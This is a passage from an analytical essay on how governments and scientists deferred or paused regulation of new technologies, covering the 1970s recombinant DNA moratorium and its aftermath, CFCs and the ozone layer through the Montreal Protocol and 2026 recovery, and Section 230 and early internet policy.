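The guidelines came out just as a dispute about a planned P3 laboratory at Harvard reached the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory was unsafe, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read about the dispute in a newspaper. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci's main achievement was to turn a question of national research policy into one of local public health, where the city had broad legal powers.

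That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work in the city and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council's ordinance also banned P4 work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that Cambridge now prohibited experiments that the NIH allowed.

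Members of Congress also wanted legal controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) covers hearings held from March to September that year. In a March 1977 television interview recounted in the magazine Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he wasn't sure he would do it again. By October he had decided that the evidence no longer supported his original fears, and he opposed a House bill to regulate the research. Many other scientists lobbied against legislation, and none of the bills became law.

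As a result, universities and companies faced different rules. The NIH could withhold money from a university that ignored its guidelines, but it had no such power over a company that took none. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Even so, Congress had in effect chosen permissive deferral for industry while the NIH was restricting academic research.

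### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Fredrickson points out that the halt forbade some of the experiments that would have shown whether such work was dangerous. In the worked example's terms, a total ban would have had a low r. But most research resumed under containment, so scientists could learn from it. This was close to the example's limited trial, with containment keeping any harm inside the trial.

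The most important evidence concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that there was no serious risk of foreign DNA turning K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen. Specialists in infectious disease agreed almost unanimously that K-12 could not even colonise a normal human gut. Before the guidelines were written, Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids (small rings of DNA) to other gut bacteria, and one working group had done calculations along the same lines. Fredrickson says that the debate moved too fast for participants to think these through. Part of the delay therefore came from the time people took to absorb evidence they already had.

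Another reassuring discovery was that the genes of animals and other complex organisms contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before it can use the genes. Bacteria cannot do this, so an animal gene spliced into *E. coli* was less likely to make a working protein than scientists had feared. Berg and Singer credit recombinant DNA methods with revealing the interruptions, which suggests that a longer halt would have delayed this evidence for ending it.

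By 1977 researchers had completed more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, though a slow or rare harm might not have shown up yet. Stronger evidence came from tests in which altered bacteria failed to compete with ordinary ones, and from signs that similar exchanges of DNA happen in nature.

The NIH made no substantial changes to the rules until the end of 1978, then relaxed them in steps. When NIH advisers proposed a broad exemption for K-12 in 1979, critics replied that supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people at higher levels than predicted, and that experiments with a mouse tumour virus had given worrying results. But some of the most cautious scientists had changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's in 1974, came to regard work with K-12 as harmless and, according to the National Library of Medicine, asked for looser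 rules.

In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and that millions of them had caused no documented harm to public health. Luck is unlikely to explain such a long record, especially since much of it came after the rules were relaxed, so the fears about ordinary experiments were probably wrong. The halt was not necessarily a mistake, given how little anyone knew in 1974. The record also provides much less evidence about the risks of the most dangerous pathogens, because researchers continued to handle them under strict containment.

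### What the pause cost

Human insulin is a useful benchmark because scientists were already discussing how to make it in bacteria in 1974. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first version in October 1982, a little over eight years after the Berg letter. The seven-month pause can explain only a small part of those eight years, and the guidelines lasted much longer and affected the research more.

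Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how three groups dealt with the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard went to Britain to use one, and even there was limited to rat genes. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a researcher cloned the rat gene in early 1977 using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, and the laboratory eventually destroyed those clones. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the P4 requirement by building an artificial gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Its bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978.

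Yi argues that someone else might have won the race to make insulin with recombinant DNA if Asilomar had never happened. It is less clear that insulin would have arrived sooner. Genentech produced insulin about nineteen months after arranging for outside chemists to make the gene, and manufacturing and clinical trials took up most of the four years between that result and approval. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than expected because the science was harder than anyone had thought. They had a reason to play down the drawbacks of rules they had helped to create, but Genentech's timetable supports their account. Most people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime, so a delay would have harmed them less than a delay to a first treatment.

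Other research may have lost more. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker, 8 1 1977* (Fornell, 1977) describes industrial work on *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that produce many antibiotics. The guidelines required P4 laboratories for some of these experiments, and none were available. Nobody knows which medicines the experiments would have produced, so this loss is impossible to estimate.

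### Why the halt was short

The field was small enough for Berg to choose the participants himself and fit most of its leading scientists into one conference centre. Commercial investment was also small. Genentech was founded more than a year after Asilomar, but Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon made up at least 95 per cent of the technique's use. A voluntary halt in the early 1980s would have needed the consent of companies with investors to satisfy.

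There was some commercial interest even in 1974. That November, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed the Berg letter. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says Berg was horrified when he found out a few weeks before Asilomar. Cobb thinks that if the news had spread, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Cohen said he would not profit personally, and later argued that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow the NIH guidelines.

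The NIH's control of funding gave most American laboratories a strong reason to comply, though the NIH did not catch every breach. The UCSF case came to light through rumours, and the researchers had kept working with the clones after learning of their mistake. The rules were also easier to relax because they were guidelines. The NIH could change its own document, while relaxing a law would have required another vote in Congress. Berg and Singer consider this flexibility one of the main benefits of the scientists' early caution.

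Local rules lasted longer. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own regulations on recombinant DNA. Companies came to like many of these rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen chose a site in 1980, an internal document described Cambridge as a place where the battle "has been fought", unlike its neighbours. The Genetics Institute, another company, tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected and the city considered a ban. It then opened in Boston, where its arrival set off a fight over a new ordinance, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Cities without rules could still impose them, and companies did not want to build an expensive laboratory before they knew what those cities would decide.

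### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer but did not. Signer, an MIT biologist, wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

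Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethics deliberately, because they had little time, the applications were speculative, and the risk to public health was more urgent. This is a reasonable defence of a narrow agenda, since the participants barely managed to agree on containment, but a weaker one for ignoring weapons. Weapons were not a speculative subject, because the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb says that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. Discussing weapons would probably not have exposed the programme, however.

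In Cambridge, a board of mostly people with no background in the field studied recombinant DNA research for months and reached conclusions close to the NIH's, which suggests that the case for excluding the public was weak. But the board too set aside the "philosophical issues" as outside its remit, so public participation did not by itself bring ethics into the decision.

Assessments around Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were divided along similar lines. Imperiale and Casadevall, both microbiologists, call the conference a remarkable success, although they think its participants greatly overstated the dangers. Yi, a historian, considers the moratorium well intentioned but says it failed to address the commercial motives already shaping the field. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, add that European scientists had a larger part in writing the guidelines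 than most histories suggest.

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents returned to Asilomar for a conference that tried to correct the omissions. They included social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities, and they spent much of their time on biological weapons and public involvement. According to Cobb, who was there, they had too many subjects to reach a single agreement. They published 27 statements, each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. They said little about the experiments behind later pauses on pathogen research, and did not discuss human genetic engineering.

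## CFCs and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1987

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Companies went on making CFCs while scientists tested the theory. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but no worldwide agreement limited production until the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

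CFCs made refrigerators safer. Early models used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which can poison people when they leak. In 1928, chemists working for General Motors found that CFCs did the same job with little toxicity and no risk of fire. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, make foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s, the American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy.

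### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they survive until air currents carry them up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then passes it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can repeat the process. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

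The delay between the production of a CFC and its effect on ozone depends on how people use it. Spray cans release their gas quickly, but refrigerators hold it for years and insulating foam for decades. Once released, the gas takes about three years to reach the ozone layer at middle latitudes and five in the polar regions, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. They give average atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most important kinds. More than a third of the CFC-12 released in any year is still in the atmosphere a century later.

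CFCs last so long that their concentration can keep rising even when production is steady. The amount in the atmosphere changes by E − S/τ each year, where E is yearly emissions, S is the amount already there and τ is the average lifetime. For CFC-12, only about 1 per cent of S disappears each year, so emissions have to fall a long way before the total stops rising. In 1986, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

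### The warning and the aerosol ban

The *Nature* paper got little attention at first. In September 1974, Molina and Rowland presented their work at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant.

A US government task force from thirteen federal agencies spent four months reviewing the evidence. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response* (Schulz, 1975) reports that scientists had already found CFCs accumulating in the atmosphere and had shown in the laboratory that ultraviolet light frees chlorine from CFCs and that the chlorine breaks down ozone. They had not yet observed either reaction in the stratosphere.

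The task force proposed ending all uses that released CFC-11 or CFC-12 into the air. The restrictions would go ahead unless someone disproved a major part of the theory within about two and a half years.

The task force based its reasoning on the long delay between cause and effect. The public would not worry about a harm that nobody could see, and the people who suffered might not be those who had enjoyed the products. By the time anyone could measure the damage, much of it would already have happened, and it would continue for years after the releases stopped. The task force concluded that once a future harm was reasonably certain, officials should treat it as if it were occurring today.

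But the agencies were to start writing rules only if a forthcoming study by the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the assessment. Schulz found this condition hard to justify, because the academy was also only reviewing existing literature. He suspected it was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and those that wanted proof of harm. Industry complained that the task force had prejudged the issue. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC sprays and sued to force a decision.

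The academy's September 1976 report supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a short chronology of the dispute. Federal agencies nevertheless proposed a phase-out of CFC sprays the following month.

By then, many companies had started to switch. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and competitors followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that CFC releases from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of roughly 40 per cent before the federal ban began. From 15 October 1978, manufacturers could no longer make CFCs for most sprays. The exemptions included some inhalers and products for aircraft maintenance.

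The ban came before anyone had detected damage to the ozone layer. It also addressed the easiest part of the problem, because other propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks already existed. Consumers hardly noticed the change. In Mexico, the alternatives were so much cheaper that the aerosol industry led its own transition.

### Postponing the other controls

The EPA had expected to decide in 1979 whether to control CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and other products. The evidence at first seemed to favour controls. In November 1979 the academy estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5 per cent of the ozone layer. The following April, the EPA announced that the United States intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels. In October 1980 it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a formal step before a proposed rule. Maxwell and Briscoe say the agency planned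 to extend controls to other uses and eventually to ban the chemicals.

The plan went no further. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The notice drew heavy criticism at hearings in July 1981 on the effects on small businesses, and the new Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider regulation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the academy's next reports lowered the estimated loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) lists no federal action between the aerosol ban of March 1978 and the Montreal Protocol.

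Lobbying may not have been decisive. Maxwell and Briscoe think the alliance was hardly needed by then, because the public had lost interest once CFCs disappeared from American spray cans. The ban had dealt with the use that people saw every day, which made it harder to draw attention to the other uses.

The lower estimates were a reasonable argument for less urgency but weak evidence of safety. The predicted loss had fallen by a factor of at least four in about four years, which suggested that the predictions could easily change again. In addition, none of the models predicted the ozone loss already beginning over Antarctica.

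Andersen, Rockström and colleagues show in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that emissions of ozone-depleting gases stayed roughly level from 1975 to 1984, as falling aerosol use offset growth in other uses, such as electronics. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987. Even during the level years, each year's releases added to the chlorine already in the atmosphere.

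### Europe's position

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, took much weaker measures than the United States. In 1980 it decided to freeze capacity for making CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to cut their use in sprays by 30 per cent from 1976 levels. Companies such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) continued to sell CFCs for sprays. According to the notes to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992), the Community's position was slow to change partly because its committee of environment officials worked by consensus, which let Britain block stricter controls even when other members supported them.

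In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), Andersen, Sherman and colleagues estimate that cosmetic and household sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. European companies said they had no alternatives, although the sprays they sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban.

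Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the aerosol ban. American manufacturers therefore had good reason to oppose any further rule that did not also bind their European competitors.

### DuPont's reasons for waiting

In a September 1986 statement, DuPont explained why it had believed "there was time to develop the needed scientific understanding" before any harm occurred. The theory predicted that ozone would decline only gradually, and the company had expected scientists to answer the main questions fairly quickly. World CFC production had also stopped growing. Measurements showed no lasting change in total global ozone over twenty years, and models predicted no significant change for several decades.

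This argument was coherent, but it depended on assumptions that failed. By 1986 the company had concluded that an adequate understanding would take many more years. CFCs would continue to accumulate even if production stayed level, and a global average could conceal a severe loss in one region. The statement does not mention the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists had reported sixteen months earlier.

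In the statement, DuPont now thought it prudent to limit emissions while research continued, and it supported an international agreement to do so. Production had returned to mid-1970s levels, nobody could say what growth rate was safe, and finding out might take decades. DuPont had previously waited because the science was uncertain, but once it stopped expecting a quick answer, it saw that uncertainty as a reason for limits.

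### The pause in work on substitutes

DuPont started looking for alternatives to CFCs in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. Some candidates seemed safe for the environment and physically suitable for some existing uses. But the company withdrew funding from the programme in the early 1980s, as Maxwell and Briscoe describe. The threat of regulation had receded, and customers would not pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. Richard Heckert, who later chaired the company, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more.

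DuPont returned to substitutes in 1986. In its statement that year, it said that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives to develop them. With the right incentives, it thought companies could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years, including time for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to equipment.

If the EPA had gone ahead with its 1980 plan and the same five-year estimate had applied, substitutes might have been available in quantity around 1985. This is a rough inference, since some of the chemistry was harder in 1980 than in 1986. Without a rule, companies lost the commercial reason to develop the substitutes that would make a later rule affordable. Permissive deferral therefore kept q, the chance of withdrawing a bad technology, low. The worked example leaves out this harm because it treats q as fixed.

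### What the record shows about the companies

DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research before restricting CFCs. Its spokesmen said businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. The company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

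The companies also paid for serious research while regulation was deferred. In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland's paper, DuPont invited other manufacturers to discuss what happened to CFCs in the environment. Andersen and colleagues say that the resulting programme eventually gave at least $20 million to universities and government laboratories.

Other accusations are less well supported. Andersen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the treaty, say that industry "ruthlessly organized" sceptics and tried to blacklist academics who used their research to argue for regulation. They rely largely on earlier books about the controversy. They also mention a newspaper report that the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* had suggested Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, but this isn't evidence about DuPont.

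Some critics of regulation accused chemical companies of inventing the ozone problem because their CFC patents were expiring and they wanted to sell something new. This fits poorly with the decade DuPont spent resisting controls, and its officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part in the decision.

Profit probably played a part in DuPont's support for restricting CFCs. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, because the aerosol ban left American factories with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. But customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

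When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, its executives said they had considered only the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, however, that the company had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Their account is more convincing, although DuPont may also have been responding sincerely to new evidence. They do not show that DuPont had concealed proof that CFCs were harmful.

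### From Vienna to Montreal

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, of March 1985, committed its members to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limit on any chemical. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances thought capable of altering the ozone layer. The convention in effect deferred international regulation, though it gave diplomats a framework to which they could later add binding controls.

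Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every southern spring since at least 1981. Several research stations had recorded a drop of about 20 per cent that year. According to Andersen and colleagues, none published the results at the time or checked with the other stations. Japanese scientists reported low readings in 1984 without recognising their importance. The scientists most involved in ozone policy expected a slow, general decline, so they were not following the Antarctic data closely.

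In the worked example, s is the chance that using a technology reveals its harm. With CFCs, instruments detected the harm four years before the people who needed to know found out. Better communication between research stations would have raised s at almost no cost.

Farman blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, but he had no proof, and other scientists thought natural changes in the atmosphere might explain it. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the hole broke the political stalemate even as the scientific dispute intensified, because the public could picture a hole in the sky much more easily than a gradual decline in ozone.

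DuPont's change of policy also drew on work by its own scientists. In June 1986, two of them, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to examine what would happen if CFC production continued to grow. Using models similar to those in a recent World Meteorological Organization assessment, they found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming. A global limit would at least bind DuPont's European rivals as well.

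On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. DuPont supported the agreement, though it had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. The EPA had wanted to phase out the chemicals within ten.

Firm evidence about the hole came just after the signing. Research aircraft found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the cycle above) in the Antarctic stratosphere. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

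According to the EPA's figures, a 50 per cent cut was too small to stop chlorine from accumulating. But the protocol was designed to be revised, with expert panels to review the science, technology and costs. In 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision, since members corrected an inadequate first version within five years.

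Replacing CFCs also turned out to be easier than most companies had predicted. The chemicals were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so even an expensive substitute had little effect on what customers paid. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water-based products, or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to invent a new solvent. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of former CFC uses switched to another family of fluorinated chemicals. Few companies had any reason to find out how replaceable CFCs were before governments announced a limit.

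### Two estimates of what earlier action would have achieved

Willi and colleagues calculate what would have happened if the whole world had begun replacing CFCs in 1975. They assume that spray makers cut their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by 97 per cent, that makers of insulating foam halve their use of CFC-11, and that nobody uses CFC-113, a solvent. From 1980, HCFC-22, a related chemical that lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere, replaces a fifth of the CFC-12 in refrigeration. Better servicing of equipment reduces remaining production by another quarter. CFCs continue to meet any remaining needs until their historical phase-out.

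The model then estimates when the gas produced each year escapes from sprays, refrigerators and foam. It uses the resulting concentrations to calculate the combined ozone-destroying power of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. Over middle latitudes, the peak is about 20 per cent lower than it was in reality, and it returns to 1980 levels about 20 years sooner. Over the poles, the peak is about 30 per cent lower and the return to 1980 levels comes about 25 years sooner.

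The ozone hole still forms in this scenario, because the polar peak is about as high as the actual level in 1985, but the hole is smaller and less severe. The real atmosphere has since spent three decades above that level. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and early action would have avoided warming equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, about 16 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

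*A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* (Ha-Duong et al., 2003) reaches a more optimistic result. It models cuts beginning in the late 1970s that keep chlorine below the threshold for an ozone hole.

| | Ha-Duong and colleagues | Willi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of cuts | Late 1970s | 1975 |
| Size of cuts | Enough to keep chlorine below the threshold | What substitutes and better servicing might have achieved |
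| Ozone hole | Avoided | Smaller, and gone about 25 years sooner |

The disagreement comes from the size of the cuts. The starting date cannot explain it, because the policy that starts later is the one that avoids the ozone hole. Ha-Duong and colleagues model cuts large enough to meet a target, while Willi and colleagues start from a list of possible substitutions and calculate the result. Willi and colleagues also cut only CFCs, while other chemicals that destroy ozone (carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, halons and methyl bromide) follow their historical path.

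Willi and colleagues conclude that the 1974 warning came too late to prevent the hole. Their conclusion holds for the cuts they model but not necessarily for every possible policy, and they accept that larger cuts would have lowered the peak further. Ha-Duong and colleagues' result suggests that, in atmospheric terms, there was still enough time to prevent the hole. It is harder to say whether industry could have made such large cuts that quickly.

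Some of the assumptions that Willi and colleagues call conservative are generous. They justify several of the 1975 substitutions by citing technology that companies announced only between 1988 and 1990, including a new cleaner for electronics and equipment for recycling the gas in car air conditioners. Engineers might have developed these earlier if asked, but they would have needed some time. The scenario also assumes that every country acts at once, although Europe was unwilling to give up CFCs even in hairspray.

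Neither estimate measures the illnesses that the delay caused. The EPA has estimated that full implementation of the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 1.6 million deaths from skin cancer in the United States. That figure compares the protocol with no controls at all, so it doesn't measure the harm from waiting until 1987. The delay must have caused some additional cancers, and many of the people who develop them were children, or not yet born, when governments made the decision.

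### Was the delay reasonable?

Willi and colleagues say they are not calling the historical path unreasonable. In the 1970s many scientists still doubted the theory, forecasts put noticeable ozone loss in the middle of the twenty-first century, and nobody could do a credible cost-benefit analysis without knowing what would replace CFCs. The paper's co-authors include McFarland, the former DuPont scientist, and Stephen Andersen, who worked on the phase-out from the government side, so this is not just the industry's view of itself. The European Environment Agency later used CFCs as a case study of early warnings, but the 1974 warning looks more certain now than it did then.

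These points justify caution about banning every use in 1975, but they are a weaker defence of doing almost nothing more until 1987. The task force had already explained why officials could not wait to measure the damage, and its argument did not depend on the exact forecast. A smaller predicted loss was a reason to start with cheaper measures, which were available. European governments could have replaced most CFC sprays in 1979 with products that their own companies were exporting, so their delay is the hardest to defend. The American decision not to regulate CFCs in refrigeration is easier to understand, because substitutes needed more work, but the government could have given companies a reason to continue that work.

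Deferring regulation of CFCs also produced less information than it might seem. Decades of past emissions were already in the atmosphere, and scientists could study their effects whether or not factories made more, so growing production increased the risk but added little to what they could learn. By contrast, a halt on recombinant DNA experiments prevented some of the research that would have settled whether they were safe.

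The long life of CFCs further weakens the case for permissive deferral. The worked example assumed that withdrawing a bad technology stops its harm immediately. Suppose instead that withdrawal prevents only half of the harm in the second period, because the chemical is still in the air. If use is certain to reveal the problem and regulators are certain to withdraw the product, permitting it is worth 72.5, down from 95 and barely better than the 70 from a halt that reveals the truth. If use has only a 50 per cent chance of revealing the problem, permission is worth about 61, clearly less than the halt.

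The other main defence is that a global agreement may have been politically impossible until the ozone hole frightened people, in which case the early cuts in both models were never a real option. There is a good deal of truth in this. Europe was resisting stricter controls, American public interest had faded, and the Vienna Convention shows how little governments would accept in March 1985. The Montreal Protocol followed within two and a half years of the hole's discovery.

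But the hole was only one cause of the treaty. DuPont's scientists changed their advice because of growing production, and the UN had begun preparing for negotiations before the hole was discovered. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* gives most of the credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who persuaded the US government and DuPont. The aerosol ban shows that a country could act without a visible disaster. Without the hole, a treaty would probably still have come, but it would have been later and weaker.

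If the ozone hole really was necessary for regulation, this is a worrying defence of waiting, because no one had planned for such a clear warning and the models had not predicted it. If the damage had been spread evenly around the world, as scientists expected, it would have been much harder to notice, and CFC production was growing by several per cent a year.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have ended about 99 per cent of the production of chemicals that the Montreal Protocol controls. The ozone layer has recovered slowly because so much of the gas released earlier remains in the atmosphere.

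The US weather and oceans agency, NOAA (2026), reported on 4 November that this year's Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged about 9.6 million square miles during the peak season. The main cause of its size was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000, when levels peaked. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the protocol for the UN, adds that ozone loss inside the hole was less severe than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

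NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century, but the protocol does not limit CFCs and similar chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material that factories turn into other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that a 2022 assessment found larger emissions from these uses than expected. Feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s, according to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

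## The early internet, 1993 to 2018

In 1993, when the first popular graphical web browser came out, almost nobody shopped online. Over the next eight years, the US government decided three times to hold back from regulating the internet. Congress protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users posted and stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Federal officials left companies to set their own privacy standards. The worries about the internet were more general than the specific scientific theory of harm that CFC makers had faced, and officials were more afraid of stifling an industry that had barely begun.

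The White House gave its reasons for deferring regulation in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* of July 1997. It argued that business models were changing so quickly that rules would probably be out of date by the time they took effect, that laws written for telephones and television might not fit the internet, and that conflicting national rules could break up a global market. President Clinton also issued a directive telling federal agencies to encourage self-regulation (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

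The administration was selective in its restraint. It was already drafting a law to strengthen copyright online while asking people worried about privacy to see what industry could do first.

### Section 230 and liability for users' posts

Section 230 of the Communications Act was a response to two court rulings that had made it legally riskier for an online service to moderate its message boards than to ignore them. In 1991, a federal court treated CompuServe, an early online service, like a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knows or should know what the publication contains. In 1995, a New York court treated CompuServe's rival Prodigy like a newspaper, which is responsible for whatever it prints. The rulings differed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), because Prodigy used software and moderators to remove offensive messages.

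Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed the provision that became Section 230 in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Cox said he wanted to protect companies that screened content for their customers and to establish that the federal government should not regulate what people put on the internet.

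Congress tried to regulate online speech in the same package of laws. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two of its main restrictions on indecent material, but the protection for companies remained in force.

Later that year, a federal appeals court greatly widened the protection in *Zeran v. America Online*. An anonymous user of America Online (AOL) had advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threatening calls and asked AOL to remove the advertisement. It did, but a similar one soon appeared. He argued that even if AOL was not a publisher, it was at least a distributor, like the newsstand, and had to act once it knew about the posts. The court disagreed. As EFF's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* explains, the judges feared that services facing liability for every message would severely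 restrict what people could post. (EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital rights group.)

Most other appeals courts followed *Zeran*, and Section 230 came to cover search engines, online shops, social networks and even employers who provide computer access. Brookings' *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* argues that the courts passed over ambiguities in the law. Congress could have corrected them, but by 2024 it had amended Section 230 only twice. In 1998 it required services to tell customers about parental controls, and in 2018 it removed protection in some cases involving prostitution and sex trafficking.

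Section 230 was mostly a substantive choice and only partly a deferral. It had no expiry date and ordered no study. It replaced liability rules that courts were already applying, and it overrode conflicting state laws. Congress decided that people harmed by a post should sue whoever wrote it, which was little help to Zeran because he did not know who had written the posts that harmed him. Congress did defer the question of federal content regulation. The House had passed language denying the Federal Communications Commission any authority over the internet, but negotiators removed it from the final law.

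Copyright offers a partial test of the *Zeran* court's prediction. Section 230 doesn't cover intellectual property. Under a separate US law of 1998, a service can lose its protection from copyright claims if it fails to remove infringing material after a complaint. Video sites and social networks grew very large under that rule, so a duty to respond to complaints would probably not have destroyed the industry. But copyright owners have used the system to remove lawful material, which supports the court's concern about speech. Defamation complaints would have been harder to handle, since a company can rarely tell whether an accusation about a stranger is true.

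Section 230's broad protection also limited what anyone could learn about harms. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of federal cases up to September 2009, which found that nearly all Section 230 rulings came before trial. When a judge dismisses a case at the start, the company doesn't have to disclose what it knew or how much it would have cost to prevent the harm. In the worked example's terms, this lowered s, the chance that use reveals a problem.

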